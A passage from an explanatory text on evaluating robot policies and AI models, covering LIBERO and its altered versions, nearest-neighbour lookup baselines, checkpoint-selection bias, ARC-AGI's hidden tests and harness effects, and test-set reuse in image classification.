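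Progress on LIBERO-Plus doesn't imply progress on LIBERO-PRO's harder changes. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares pi0.5 with a model that learned LIBERO's tasks without demonstrations. The latter started as Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model that also accepts images. In each round, it receives camera images, reasons in words and outputs the gripper's next position. Conventional control software then moves the arm there. The model learned by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The table gives success rates in per cent.

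| Test | pi0.5 | Tang and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, unaltered | 96.9 | 74.4 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 85.7 | 62.2 |
| LIBERO-PRO, object appearance | 96.0 | 60.2 |
| LIBERO-PRO, wording | 95.8 | 73.3 |
| LIBERO-PRO, position | 20.8 | 57.5 |
| LIBERO-PRO, task | 0.75 | 57.4 |

Of the two models, pi0.5 scores higher on LIBERO and also on LIBERO-Plus, where most changes affect only the images. It loses its lead when the robot has to move differently from the demonstrations. Tang and colleagues observe that when pi0.5 is given a new instruction, it tends to carry out the task it was trained on in that scene.

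The scores with restyled objects fit this account. Restyling lowered the reasoning model's score by 14 points and pi0.5's by about 1. As with MAGICAL's allocentric robot and new colours, a policy that goes to a remembered place doesn't need to recognise what is there, so pi0.5's smaller drop doesn't show that it recognises objects better.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the contrast may come from the difference between imitating demonstrations and reasoning about the task. Their comparison can't establish this, because the models also differ in size, pretraining and the form of their actions. They also took the results for pi0.5 from earlier papers. Training the same Qwen model on LIBERO's demonstrations would separate the effect of imitation from these other differences, but Tang and colleagues avoided this kind of training, partly because they feared it would damage the model's general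 abilities.

The reasoning model was also trained on the LIBERO tasks, so its 74.4 per cent is a score in its training setting too. GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, had no LIBERO training in this study and scored 80.6 per cent through the same interface at its highest reasoning effort. A lower score from a model not trained on the tasks can be better evidence of general ability than 97 per cent from a model trained on 50 demonstrations of each. Before Tang and colleagues added the Long suite to their model's training, it solved 39.0 per cent of those tasks, compared with 0.4 per cent for the original Qwen model.

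### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and later choose which to report. Qu and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps and kept the one with the best "validation success". They then reported success over 50 rollouts per task. In describing the protocol, they don't say which episodes they used for validation or whether these differed from the episodes behind the reported score.

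The difference matters when scores are this close. Training on the Spatial, Object or Goal suite lasted 20,000 steps, which gives 20 checkpoints, and a test on one suite has 500 episodes. Suppose all 20 checkpoints had a true success rate of 97 per cent and their results varied independently. The best of them would score about 98.3 per cent on average, by luck alone. If the reported score came from the same episodes used to choose the checkpoint, it would include these extra 1.3 points, which is more than the model's 1.1-point lead over the strongest earlier method with a memory. The real effect is probably smaller, because early checkpoints are worse and the results of later ones are likely to be correlated.

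Choosing the checkpoint on separate validation episodes would remove this bias. But if those episodes came from the unaltered scenes, the choice would still favour the checkpoint that best reproduces the demonstrated tasks, which may not be the one that performs best when someone moves the bowl.

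## LIBERO: how far looking up demonstrations goes

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus show where trained models fail in altered scenes. They don't show how much of a high score the demonstrations could have supplied by themselves. One way to find out is to give the same tests to a policy that only looks up demonstrations, as Gavenski and Rodrigues did on Hopper. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, did it on LIBERO, where the policy has to work from camera images. ("VLA" stands for vision-language-action model and "kNN" for k nearest neighbours.)

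### How the lookup works

The lookup's memory holds every second frame of 1,693 demonstrations, about 137,000 entries. Each entry contains what the robot observed, the chunk of actions that followed and the number of the demonstration it came from.

During a rollout, the policy first measures the distance between the current observation q and every entry i:

d(q, i) = Σ_r (w_r / s_r) d_r(q, i).

The sum runs over several kinds of information r: the camera images, the state of the arm, the instruction, the time since the episode began and the recent past. The weight w_r sets how much each kind counts, and s_r is the typical size of its distances, so that differences in units don't matter. Two existing networks, ResNet-18 for images and CLIP for instructions, convert these inputs into lists of numbers that a program can compare. Neither network was trained on LIBERO.

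The policy then takes the k entries with the smallest distances, but at most one from each demonstration. Without this rule, the neighbours could all be successive frames of one recording. Finally, it averages their action chunks a_i, giving closer entries more weight:

α_i = exp(−d_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(−d_j / τ) and π(q) = Σ_i α_i a_i.

The temperature τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Here is an invented example with k = 3 and τ = 0.5. The action is a single number, which is how many millimetres the gripper moves left.

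| Entry | Distance | Recorded movement | exp(−d / 0.5) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration A, frame 40 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.135 | 0.67 |
| Demonstration A, frame 42 | 1.1 | 19 | skipped | none |
| Demonstration B, frame 36 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.24 |
| Demonstration C, frame 44 | 2.0 | −10 | 0.018 | 0.09 |

The gripper moves 0.67 × 20 + 0.24 × 10 − 0.09 × 10, or about 15 mm. None of the three demonstrators made exactly this movement, but an average always lies between the smallest and largest movements it combines.

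In the actual software, τ is a fixed multiple of the neighbours' average distance, so doubling every distance leaves the weights unchanged. If dim light increases the current image's distance from every stored image by the same factor, the lookup acts as before. It also cannot detect when no stored image is close.

Grachev and colleagues tested three versions of the lookup. The multimodal lookup uses the full distance with k = 13. It gives less weight to neighbours whose actions differ from those of the main group, and at every step it chooses a new chunk and combines it with overlapping earlier chunks. The image-only lookup searches only the demonstrations of the instructed task, with k = 8. The third version adds a simple transformation of the image features, trained on the demonstrations, to improve the choice of neighbours.

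### Scores beside nine trained models

All policies attempted the usual 2,000 LIBERO episodes and the same 420 LIBERO-Plus variants, 60 for each of the seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent and the drop in percentage points.

| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus variants | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi0.5 | 97.7 | 85.5 | 12.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5 | 82.6 | 14.9 |
| Lookup, multimodal | 91.7 | 82.4 | 9.3 |
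| Lookup, trained features | 93.0 | 81.7 | 11.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.9 | 80.2 | 14.6 |
| Lookup, images only | 88.7 | 75.5 | 13.2 |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2 | 74.0 | 23.1 |
| Evo-1 | 95.4 | 71.4 | 24.0 |
| X-VLA | 94.5 | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| pi0 | 71.9 | 42.9 | 29.0 |
| SmolVLA | 82.2 | 27.9 | 54.3 |
| pi0-FAST | 90.6 | 25.7 | 64.8 |

The multimodal lookup has the smallest drop, but its advantage over pi0.5 on this measure could be chance, because with 420 episodes each score on the variants has a standard error of about 2 points. The comparison is clearer with VLA-JEPA, Evo-1 and X-VLA, which all beat the multimodal lookup on LIBERO but score 8 to 18 points below it on the variants.

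Beating pi0 and SmolVLA means less, because the public copies of these models did worse than their developers reported. Fei and colleagues, for example, measured 94.2 per cent for pi0 on the unaltered tasks.

On LIBERO itself, pi0.5 leads the multimodal lookup by 6 points overall. The lookup roughly matches pi0.5 on Object and Goal but trails by 9 points on Spatial and 15 on Long. Long tasks give small errors more time to build up, which may be why a policy that only averages recorded actions does worst there.

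### What the lookup needs

Grachev and colleagues then changed one part of the multimodal lookup at a time.

| Version | LIBERO success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full multimodal lookup | 91.7 |
| Half of the demonstrations | 88.5 |
| A quarter of the demonstrations | 82.6 |
| A tenth of the demonstrations | 77.4 |
| Nearest entry only (k = 1) | 78.6 |
| No instruction | 64.6 |
| Images compared as 16×16 pixels | 57.2 |
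| No arm state, no time or no history | 91.3–91.5 |

A tenth of the demonstrations, about four per task, is enough to succeed more than three quarters of the time. LIBERO's starting positions vary so little that a few recordings cover most of them.

Without the instruction, success on the Goal suite fell from 97.6 to 8.8 per cent, roughly what guessing among ten tasks in one scene would give. On the Object suite, success stayed at 99.6 per cent, so the picture was enough to identify the task. The Goal result makes it harder to explain why Fei and colleagues found no significant loss on that suite when they left the instructions blank. If the starting positions contain clues to the task, this lookup couldn't use them.

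The drop to 78.6 per cent with k = 1 shows that the lookup does more than replay recordings. It averages nearby examples, a modest form of generalisation that adds 13 points here. The poor result with tiny images shows that the lookup also depends on what ResNet-18 learned from photographs.

With those qualifications, the experiment supports its main conclusion that a LIBERO score of about 92 per cent requires little beyond the demonstrations, a general-purpose image network and local averaging. The best models score 5 or 6 points higher, and a better lookup may close part of that gap. When Grachev and colleagues compared images using features from pi0-FAST, which had been trained on LIBERO, a lookup scored 95.0 per cent.

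### Which changes the lookup survives

The lookup can only combine recorded movements, so any LIBERO-Plus variant it solves didn't require a new kind of movement. Separating the results by kind of change shows where this applies.

| What changes | Multimodal lookup | pi0.5 | pi0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 98 | 92 | 33 |
| Background | 97 | 93 | 37 |
| Light | 92 | 100 | 43 |
| Image noise | 92 | 83 | 0 |
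| Camera | 73 | 68 | 10 |
| Layout | 67 | 83 | 42 |
| Robot's starting state | 58 | 78 | 15 |

The first five rows change only what the policy sees or reads, and there the lookup averages 90 per cent and pi0.5 averages 87. In the last two rows, the robot may have to move differently, and the lookup averages about 63 per cent against 81 for pi0.5. Pi0.5's overall lead of 3 points therefore comes from the last two rows.

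Even the lookup's 67 per cent on layout changes is hard to attribute to new behaviour, because some of those scenes only add irrelevant objects. Grachev and colleagues acknowledge that the LIBERO-Plus changes largely preserve the tasks and the paths that solve them. A high score on these variants is therefore good evidence that a model tolerates altered images and wording. That tolerance is useful in a robot, but the score doesn't show that the model can do anything its demonstrators didn't do.

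### Tuning on test episodes

LIBERO has no validation split, so Grachev and colleagues tuned the lookup on some of the test episodes. Each task has 50 numbered starting states. A search program tried 24 combinations of settings and scored each by its success rate over 400 episodes, one from each of states 40 to 49 in all 40 tasks.

Tuning on ten of the 50 test states is the same problem as choosing a checkpoint on the reported episodes, but here we can check its effect. The multimodal lookup scored 91.6 per cent on states 0 to 39, which were not used for tuning. Its score of 91.7 per cent on all 50 states implies about 92.1 per cent on the ten tuning states. That half-point difference is well within what chance could produce, so reusing those states hardly inflated the result.

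The check covers only new starting positions. The search used every task and every scene, so the chosen settings may suit LIBERO better than another benchmark. The 420 LIBERO-Plus variants were not part of the search, but they are altered versions of the same 40 tasks. Searching on these tasks doesn't make the comparison unfair to the trained models, which also had demonstrations of them.

Grachev and colleagues also propose a measure, local action consistency, that needs no rollouts. For a held-out demonstration frame, it is

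LAC = 1 − (mean squared difference from the actions of the k nearest entries) / (mean squared difference from the actions of all entries for the same task).

A value of 1 means the frames judged most similar led to identical actions, and 0 means they were no better than typical frames from the task. Across different ways of encoding the images, this measure correlated at 0.78 with the lookup's success rate. It didn't reliably rank encodings of similar quality, but it could eliminate bad ones without using test episodes.

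### Lookup as a control

Grachev and colleagues recommend reporting a lookup score alongside the scores of trained models. This would work for any benchmark that supplies demonstrations. Unlike the generalisation gap, this comparison is between two policies in the same setting, so it is informative even if a benchmark has no test variants.

A high lookup score shows that a policy can pass the test by reusing demonstrated actions, but a low score may only mean that the lookup compares observations badly. On LIBERO, replacing ResNet-18 with DINOv2, another pretrained image network, lowered the score from 91.7 to 83.4 per cent. An evaluator would need to give the lookup the same demonstrations as the trained models, tune it seriously, and report each axis of variation separately. LIBERO's dense demonstrations also favour lookup, so a benchmark with few demonstrations spread over a wide range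 of positions might give it a much lower score.

### Moved objects and new tasks

LIBERO-PRO's position and task changes would be a harder test, but nobody seems to have published a score for a lookup method on them. Grachev and colleagues leave new object placements to future work, so the only way to predict the result is from how the algorithm works.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the position change in the Object suite swaps the target with another object. The instruction stays the same and the scene looks much as before, so the nearest entries will probably come from demonstrations of the original task. Those demonstrations all lead to the target's old place, and averaging them can't produce a movement to the new one. Lookup might still succeed after a shift of a few centimetres, if the wrist camera leads it to frames recorded from a matching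 angle. It might also succeed if another task's demonstrations happened to visit the new place.

For a new task in a familiar scene, the outcome should depend on how the lookup weights images against the instruction. If images count most, the nearest entries will show the task that demonstrators always did in that scene. If the instruction counts most, they will show the requested object being fetched from wherever it stood in its own demonstrations. Either way, the arm would usually go to the wrong place.

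Anyone who runs this test has to check which instruction the policy receives. *RageVLA* (2026) reports that LIBERO-PRO's software takes the instruction from a file name that the changes don't alter, and that the usual evaluation programs pass this old instruction to the policy. In the task test, the policy then receives one goal and is scored on another, so it would fail even if it followed its instructions perfectly. The test with new wording becomes identical to the unaltered one.

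It is unclear whether this affected Zhou and colleagues' results. If it did, the models' steady scores after rewording are not evidence that they understand paraphrases, and their near-zero scores on new tasks are not evidence that they ignore instructions. It would also explain why rewording hurt Zhou and colleagues' three models so much less than Fei and colleagues' ten.

### Do the trained models use lookup?

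A model that gets the same score as a lookup doesn't necessarily work in the same way. The scores of pi0-FAST and the multimodal lookup are about a point apart on LIBERO but 57 points apart on the altered scenes, so pi0-FAST isn't equivalent to this lookup.

Grachev and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the models' actions. At each state a model visited in its LIBERO rollouts, they compared its action chunk with the image-only lookup's prediction. They measured agreement with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the prediction does no better than always giving the average action. Actions from held-out demonstrations had an R² of 0.78. The eight models they could compare ranged from 0.63 to 0.93, and five agreed with the lookup more closely than the demonstrators did.

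This shows that the models stay close to the demonstrated behaviour, but it is weak evidence that they look up demonstrations. Individual demonstrations contain accidental variation, which both the lookup and a well-trained network average out. Two good estimates of the typical action will agree with each other more than with a single demonstrator, even if one came from stored examples and the other from a general rule. The comparison also used only unaltered scenes, where a model would make the same movement whether it remembered an object's position or saw it.

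A lookup using image features from inside pi0's pretrained network scored 86.9 per cent before that network was trained on LIBERO and 17.9 per cent afterwards, while the full pi0 model scored 71.9 per cent. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, because pi0 can't just be copying the nearest examples according to those features. However, the features came from one layer of the network, and the part of pi0 that generates actions may rely on other layers.

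*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests the hypothesis on a different kind of model, Diffusion Policy, which starts from a random action sequence and removes the noise step by step, guided by the camera images. The researchers trained it on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different position. They then put the cup between those positions, where a policy that had learned how position affects movement should produce a movement between the recorded ones.

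To distinguish the two possibilities, they compared each output with the closest recorded sequence:

S = 1 − (distance from the output to the closest recording) / (distance from that recording to the second closest).

A score of 1 means exact replay, and 0.5 means halfway between the two recordings. The policy almost exactly reproduced one of the recorded sequences, even when a picture of a cat or a dog replaced the main camera's image. The paper does not claim that the recalled movement was the right one. An explicit lookup table matched Diffusion Policy's 100 per cent success with the cup in its demonstrated positions, and took about 0.009 seconds per decision, compared with 2.65 for Diffusion Policy.

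This is better evidence than a matching score, because the cup's new positions separate replay from interpolation. But it comes from one task with very few demonstrations, and He and colleagues say they don't know whether lookup would do as well with more data. Their later paper, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, found that the result doesn't hold for every kind of model. On the same data, a policy called ACT and the pretrained GR00T both interpolated between actions, but ACT coped badly with unfamiliar conditions and GR00T coped well. In slides for a talk on this work, He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) describe GR00T's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions as a mixture of interpolation and memorisation.

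These papers use "lookup" for different policies. He and colleagues mean recalling a single recording, whereas Grachev and colleagues' lookup averages several recordings and would itself count as interpolating whenever those recordings differ. Evidence that GR00T interpolates therefore rules out recall of a single recording but not lookup that averages several.

The most informative experiments move the target and then interfere with the network. Zhang and colleagues swapped the target in five Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed in 200 episodes. Five of their six models almost always went to the target's old position, but pi0.5 reached the moved target 42 times. Of those 42 cases, 29 remained after they excluded the ones where the new position was also another task's usual position.

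In pi0.5, the instruction can influence the movement through the network's processing of the image, which helps to locate the named object, or by feeding directly into the part that generates actions. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route separately. Correct reaches fell from 29 to 0 without the image route and rose from 29 to 64 without the direct route. So pi0.5 uses the object's current position, but the direct route steers the arm towards the memorised one. In pi0, neither change produced any reaches to the moved target.

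In the unaltered scenes, pi0.5 still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same place in these scenes, so its ordinary LIBERO score can't reveal the conflict between them. Without further training, Zhang and colleagues raised pi0.5's success on the Object suite's position test from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent by strengthening the image route's effect on the predicted movement and removing the direct route's effect.

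## ARC-AGI: hidden test tasks and the effect of repeated testing

Anyone can download LIBERO and its altered versions and practise on them before reporting a score, but the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles, keeps part of its test secret. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced ARC to measure how well a system handles tasks that neither it nor its developer has seen.

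### New inputs and new puzzles

Each puzzle has a few demonstration pairs, 3.3 on average, and usually one test input. Each pair shows a coloured grid before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and build the output grid for the test input, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, but the solver gets three attempts, partly because a puzzle may be slightly ambiguous.

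Suppose in three pairs a red shape slides to the right until it touches a blue wall. In the test input, the shape is in a different row and the wall is further away. A lookup policy that returned the output of the most similar pair would fail because the correct grid doesn't occur in any demonstration, and averaging the three outputs wouldn't produce it either. Each puzzle therefore tests its rule on an input that the demonstrations didn't show. As in MAGICAL, the correct answer is the one people would infer, and Chollet reports that at least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle.

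A developer could still solve the puzzles by hand and write the rules into a program, so Chollet also kept whole puzzles separate. He released 400 for training and 400 for public evaluation, and held back 200 for private evaluation. People made most of the puzzles by hand, because a developer who worked out how a generating program operates could solve everything it produces. CoinRun's held-out levels have this weakness. Chollet conceded that the 1,000 puzzles may overlap in the ideas they use, and that he had no measure of how much generalisation the evaluation puzzles require.

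The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), which Chollet co-founded, now runs the benchmark and divides the hidden tasks by who can see them. The last column below gives the numbers for the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that ARC Prize calls environments.

| Set | Who can see the tasks | Main use | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Showing the format | 25 |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize and, during a test, the servers of the company whose model it is testing | Scores of commercial models | 55 |
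| Fully private | ARC Prize and a very few partners | Final ranking in competitions | 55 |

ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test companies' leading models, which run on the companies' own servers, so it has to send them the tasks. It requires these companies to agree not to retain the data. In its 2025 competition, ARC Prize displayed rankings based on the semi-private set while the contest was running, but chose the winners by their scores on the private set. Entrants had to share their solutions before seeing their final scores.

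### Hidden games unlike the public ones

Keeping the test puzzles hidden may not have been enough to protect the first two versions of ARC. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could prepare a model for them anyway. The model invents puzzles like the public ones, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, its training could cover nearly every kind of puzzle in the hidden set without anyone having seen a hidden puzzle.

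ARC Prize believes something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's colour code in its reasoning (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. This suggests ARC material was in the training data, which is unsurprising for a public benchmark. It doesn't show that Google trained on invented puzzles or that hidden ones leaked.

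For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the designers deliberately made the hidden environments unlike the public ones, with a wider range of mechanics and little overlap. They also tested environments for similarity, and considered two too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

In ARC-AGI-3, the agent sees a 64×64 grid, presses keys or clicks on cells, and has to discover the rules and the goal. It gets no demonstrations, so the benchmark doesn't test imitation, but its way of separating public from hidden tasks could serve an imitation benchmark. If people need h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent. Credit for beating people is capped, and later levels count for more.

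The hidden environments are also harder, for both people and AI, so the gap between a model's public and hidden scores would reflect both unfamiliar mechanics and greater difficulty. Comparing how people do on the two sets would help separate these effects, as Reda and colleagues' extra training runs did for the walking robots.

### Software built around public games

A high score on the public set is very weak evidence of ability. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100 per cent on that set by replaying recorded human play, as the replay policy did on MountainCar. For this reason, ARC Prize never puts public scores on its official leaderboard. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores for coding agents on the 25 public games and limits its conclusions to those games. The experimenters hid the games' names,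 but two of the models came out after the games became public and might have recognised them from the screen.

A harness, the program that passes observations to a model, returns its actions to the game and manages what it remembers, can also overfit, though more subtly. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public environments, then tested them on the rest of the public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a version of one environment, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. On another environment, BP35, it scored 0 per cent both with and without the harness.

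*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the harnesses' performance on seen environments doesn't carry over to unseen ones. But it doesn't list TR87 or BP35 among the three environments the researchers targeted. By that account, the Duke harness carried over almost perfectly to one new environment and not at all to another, which shows that transfer is unreliable rather than absent. An average over the other 22 public environments would be better evidence than two examples.

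Hidden tasks also don't prevent a company from training its model on many games of the same general type. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. The model scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record, and ARC Prize attributed the rise to better reasoning. It improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The Witness results would be consistent with training on similar games, but they don't show what data Anthropic used.

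### 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on the same day

Verified scores on the semi-private set rose quickly in 2026.

| Model | Reported | Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |

The two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra come from the same hidden environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two test setups differ in what the model can keep from one action to the next. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Users can set how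 much the model reasons, and ARC Prize tested six settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Each of the two headline scores is the best of six, and they come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter scores 35.9 points higher than Standard. The adapter's lowest score is 34 points above the best Standard score, so memory affects scores far more here than reasoning effort does. The adapter runs at maximum effort also cost less, at $17,332 against $26,098 for Standard.

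Both scores come from the same environments, so this gap is not a generalisation gap. In effect, ARC Prize tested two policies that share a model. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to someone who will use the model with those features. The Standard score allows a more even comparison between companies, though it may disadvantage a model trained to rely on preserved reasoning.

OpenAI had raised this problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent with the two settings, compared with 7.8 per cent on the official test. That would be almost a fivefold rise rather than a tripling, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. Chollet replied that general settings available to all users are acceptable, but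 harnesses made for the benchmark are not. ARC Prize now reports and labels results from both of its harnesses.

Harness labels are easily dropped when scores are reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. Under the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol scored 7.8 per cent.

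### The best of twenty equal models

Even a secret test loses some of its value if researchers use it repeatedly to choose between models. Suppose a laboratory has 20 models, each with a true success rate of 50 per cent, and tests each on 100 independent episodes. A single score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If the laboratory reports only the highest of the 20 scores, that score will be about 59 per cent on average.

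In general, for k equally good models with success rate p, each tested on n episodes, the expected best score is about

p + c_k √(p(1 − p)/n),

where c_k is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The table gives the expected best score in per cent when p is 50 per cent.

| Models compared | 100 episodes each | 1,000 episodes each | 10,000 episodes each |
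|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 55.8 | 51.8 | 50.6 |
| 20 | 59.3 | 53.0 | 50.9 |
| 100 | 62.5 | 54.0 | 51.3 |

A model with a true success rate of 50 per cent has about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding in 60 or more of 100 episodes. The chance that at least one of 20 such models does so is about 44 per cent. This can happen without any cheating or memorisation. If the laboratory tests its winner on 100 new episodes, the expected score is still 50 per cent.

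Real models usually share some mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.75, the expected inflation halves, from 9.3 to about 4.7 points. Real models also differ in quality, so the winner will usually be better than average as well as lucky. Choosing a LIBERO checkpoint by its test score can inflate that score in the same way.

### Selecting models on the test domain

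Fresh episodes remove this kind of luck, but selection can also adapt a model to the test setting itself. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured that effect for image classifiers. It compared nine learning algorithms on seven datasets, each divided into domains. In one dataset, each domain contains handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The algorithms trained on all domains but one and were tested on the one left out.

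For each algorithm and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 20 models with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, and used three methods to pick one. Training-domain validation picks the model that does best on held-out images from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation repeats training with each training domain withheld in turn and picks the settings that do best on the withheld domains. Oracle selection uses images from the test domain, and they don't consider this a valid way to run a benchmark.

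The table shows accuracy for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Ordinary training minimises the average error on all the training images, while IRM looks for features that support the same best classifier in every domain. In Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits, the relation between colour and label changes from domain to domain.

| Selection method | Ordinary, 7 datasets | IRM, 7 datasets | Ordinary, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
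|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Ordinary training beats IRM by one point when researchers select models on the training domains, but loses by 0.3 points when they select on the test domain. Tuning IRM on the test domain and ordinary training on the training domains would give IRM a lead of 2.2 points. The reversal comes entirely from Colored MNIST; without that dataset, ordinary training also leads when models are selected on the test domain, by 70.7 to 69.0.

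Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models on one part of the test domain's images and scored them on another, so the extra 18 points for IRM on Colored MNIST aren't the luck described above. Some of the 20 models did work better in that domain, and identifying them required images from that domain. The oracle score therefore shows what IRM can do with help from the test domain, while the benchmark is supposed to measure performance in an unseen domain.

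"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" recommends that every algorithm include a method for choosing its settings. It also recommends that researchers limit access to the test domain and label results as "oracle" when they used test-domain data to choose settings. The paper's own experiments allowed 20 test-domain queries per algorithm, one for each choice of settings, and did not allow choosing between checkpoints.

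These results are also a reason for caution about choosing methods for MAGICAL on some axes of variation and testing them on others. Holding out a training domain for validation is similar, and on average it did worse than ordinary validation on the training domains, though most of that loss again came from Colored MNIST. Validating on one kind of change helps only if methods that cope with it also tend to cope with the change in the final test.

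### A new test set and nearly the same ranking

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same public test images for nearly a decade. If their choices had mostly exploited quirks of those images, the apparent progress should have shrunk on new ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test sets for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and tested a wide range of existing models on them.

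Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking hardly changed. On ImageNet, the relation was roughly

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

with both accuracies in per cent. A model that scored 70 per cent on the old images would score about 57.5 on the new ones, and a model that scored 80 would score about 68.6. The better model's lead grows from 10 points to 11. On CIFAR-10, each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new ones.

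Recht and colleagues split the fall in accuracy into three parts: adaptation to the old test images, a difference between the old and new image distributions, and sampling error. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error is at most about one percentage point. The more accurate models lost less accuracy, which suggests that adaptation wasn't the main cause. If it were, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, because researchers had had more time to tune them on the old images.

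Small differences in how people selected the images seem a more likely cause. When Recht and colleagues made two other ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates, favouring images that more workers had matched to the label, average accuracy fell by 3.2 points on one and rose by 2.1 on the other. They can't rule out that reusing the test set lowered every model's score by about the same amount, which would not change their ranking.

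### When a benchmark has few settings

This is good evidence that years of competition on a public test set needn't ruin its ranking of models. But ImageNet has thousands of test images, each with its own objects, background and lighting, so a model can't gain much by fitting a few of them. By contrast, a thousand episodes in one CALVIN room all share the same furniture and textures.

Suppose 20 policies are equally good on average over all rooms, but each policy's success rate varies from room to room by a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, independently of the others. The best of the 20 in one room will on average score 9.3 points higher there than it does elsewhere. As with CALVIN's single test room, running more episodes there doesn't help. If researchers choose by average success over four rooms, the expected excess falls to 4.7 points, and with 55 rooms it would be about 1.3.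 (The 5 points are invented.)

Recht and colleagues also tried to keep the kind of image the same. Their result supports relying on a ranking when the new test resembles the old one, but not when someone deliberately changes something the old test held fixed. On LIBERO, pi0.5 lost its lead over Tang and colleagues' reasoning model once the objects moved. Such a reversal can happen even if no test set is reused.

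The preserved ranking is also less reassuring for models with nearly equal scores. The ImageNet models ranged from 21 to 83 per cent accuracy on the old images, and most large differences remained on the new ones. But the top model fell to third, and the fourth-placed model, which had been only 0.4 points behind it, rose to first. Leading methods on LIBERO and CALVIN often differ by 0.4 points or less.

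### Secrecy and reproducibility

A secret test protects against replayed solutions and makes it harder to tune a model to particular tasks, but it also keeps outsiders from looking for faulty environments, repeating a run, or changing one property at a time to find out what a model has learned. An open benchmark is more useful for research into why policies fail. Zhou and colleagues, for example, could show that pi0.5 depends on remembered positions only because LIBERO is public.

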